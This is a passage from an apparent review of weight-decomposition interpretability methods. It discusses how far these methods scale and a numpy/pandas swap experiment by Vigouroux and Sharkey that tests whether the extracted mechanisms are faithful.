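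The question matters for other methods too, because joint fine-tuning is an easy way to repair a replacement whose errors add up. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small with products of sparse matrices. Errors accumulated across layers, leaving a loss of 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. Some of that gain may come from more accurate matrices and some from matrices that compensate for each other's errors. Putting a few of the fine-tuned matrices back among the original ones would help show how much comes from each.

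### How far the methods have scaled

Neither method has yet produced a faithful replacement for a full large language model. The adapters work in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they explain only the changes that fine-tuning made to the MLPs, and they leave the base MLPs and all the attention layers as they were. Bridges to weight-sparse models could in principle cover the whole network, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

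The four-layer network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 28 million parameters, not counting those that translate between tokens and vectors. The larger reasoning model has over a thousand times as many. In their online post, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) are more cautious in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They write that reaching the leading models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answer to check the results against.

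Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a network uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the remainder $\Delta$ is subject to adversarial removal, so the small parts have to reproduce the network's behavior without it. On all other text, $\Delta$ stays fully on. For CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% as much computation as fully decomposing the four-layer network. They also applied the method to a 12-layer network with 85 million parameters, again not counting the token vectors. There, the chosen inputs were just two lines of Python: "import numpy as", which normally continues with "np", and "import pandas as", which continues with "pd".

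They then swapped the output directions of a few parts between the two lines. The edited network completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because training never rewarded the parts for working after a swap. The researchers tried only the two pairs of parts they report, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. The edit applies directly to the original network, because the parts are pieces of its weights.

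This result required training on ordinary text too, even though the researchers wanted to explain only two lines. When they trained on those lines alone, the parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them also disrupted the network on unrelated text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that two memorized completions are an easy case. They also warn that a network may perform one task in several redundant ways. The decomposition could then reproduce the behavior using only some of them and leave the rest in $\Delta$, where nobody would examine them.

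A commenter on the online post asked whether the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens, since the most important circuits might be in use much more often. One of the researchers replied that the method had captured a general mechanism for attending to the previous token, with two parts that are active on nearly every token. But the method would have trouble separating the circuits in a layer if there were many of them and all were in use on every token.
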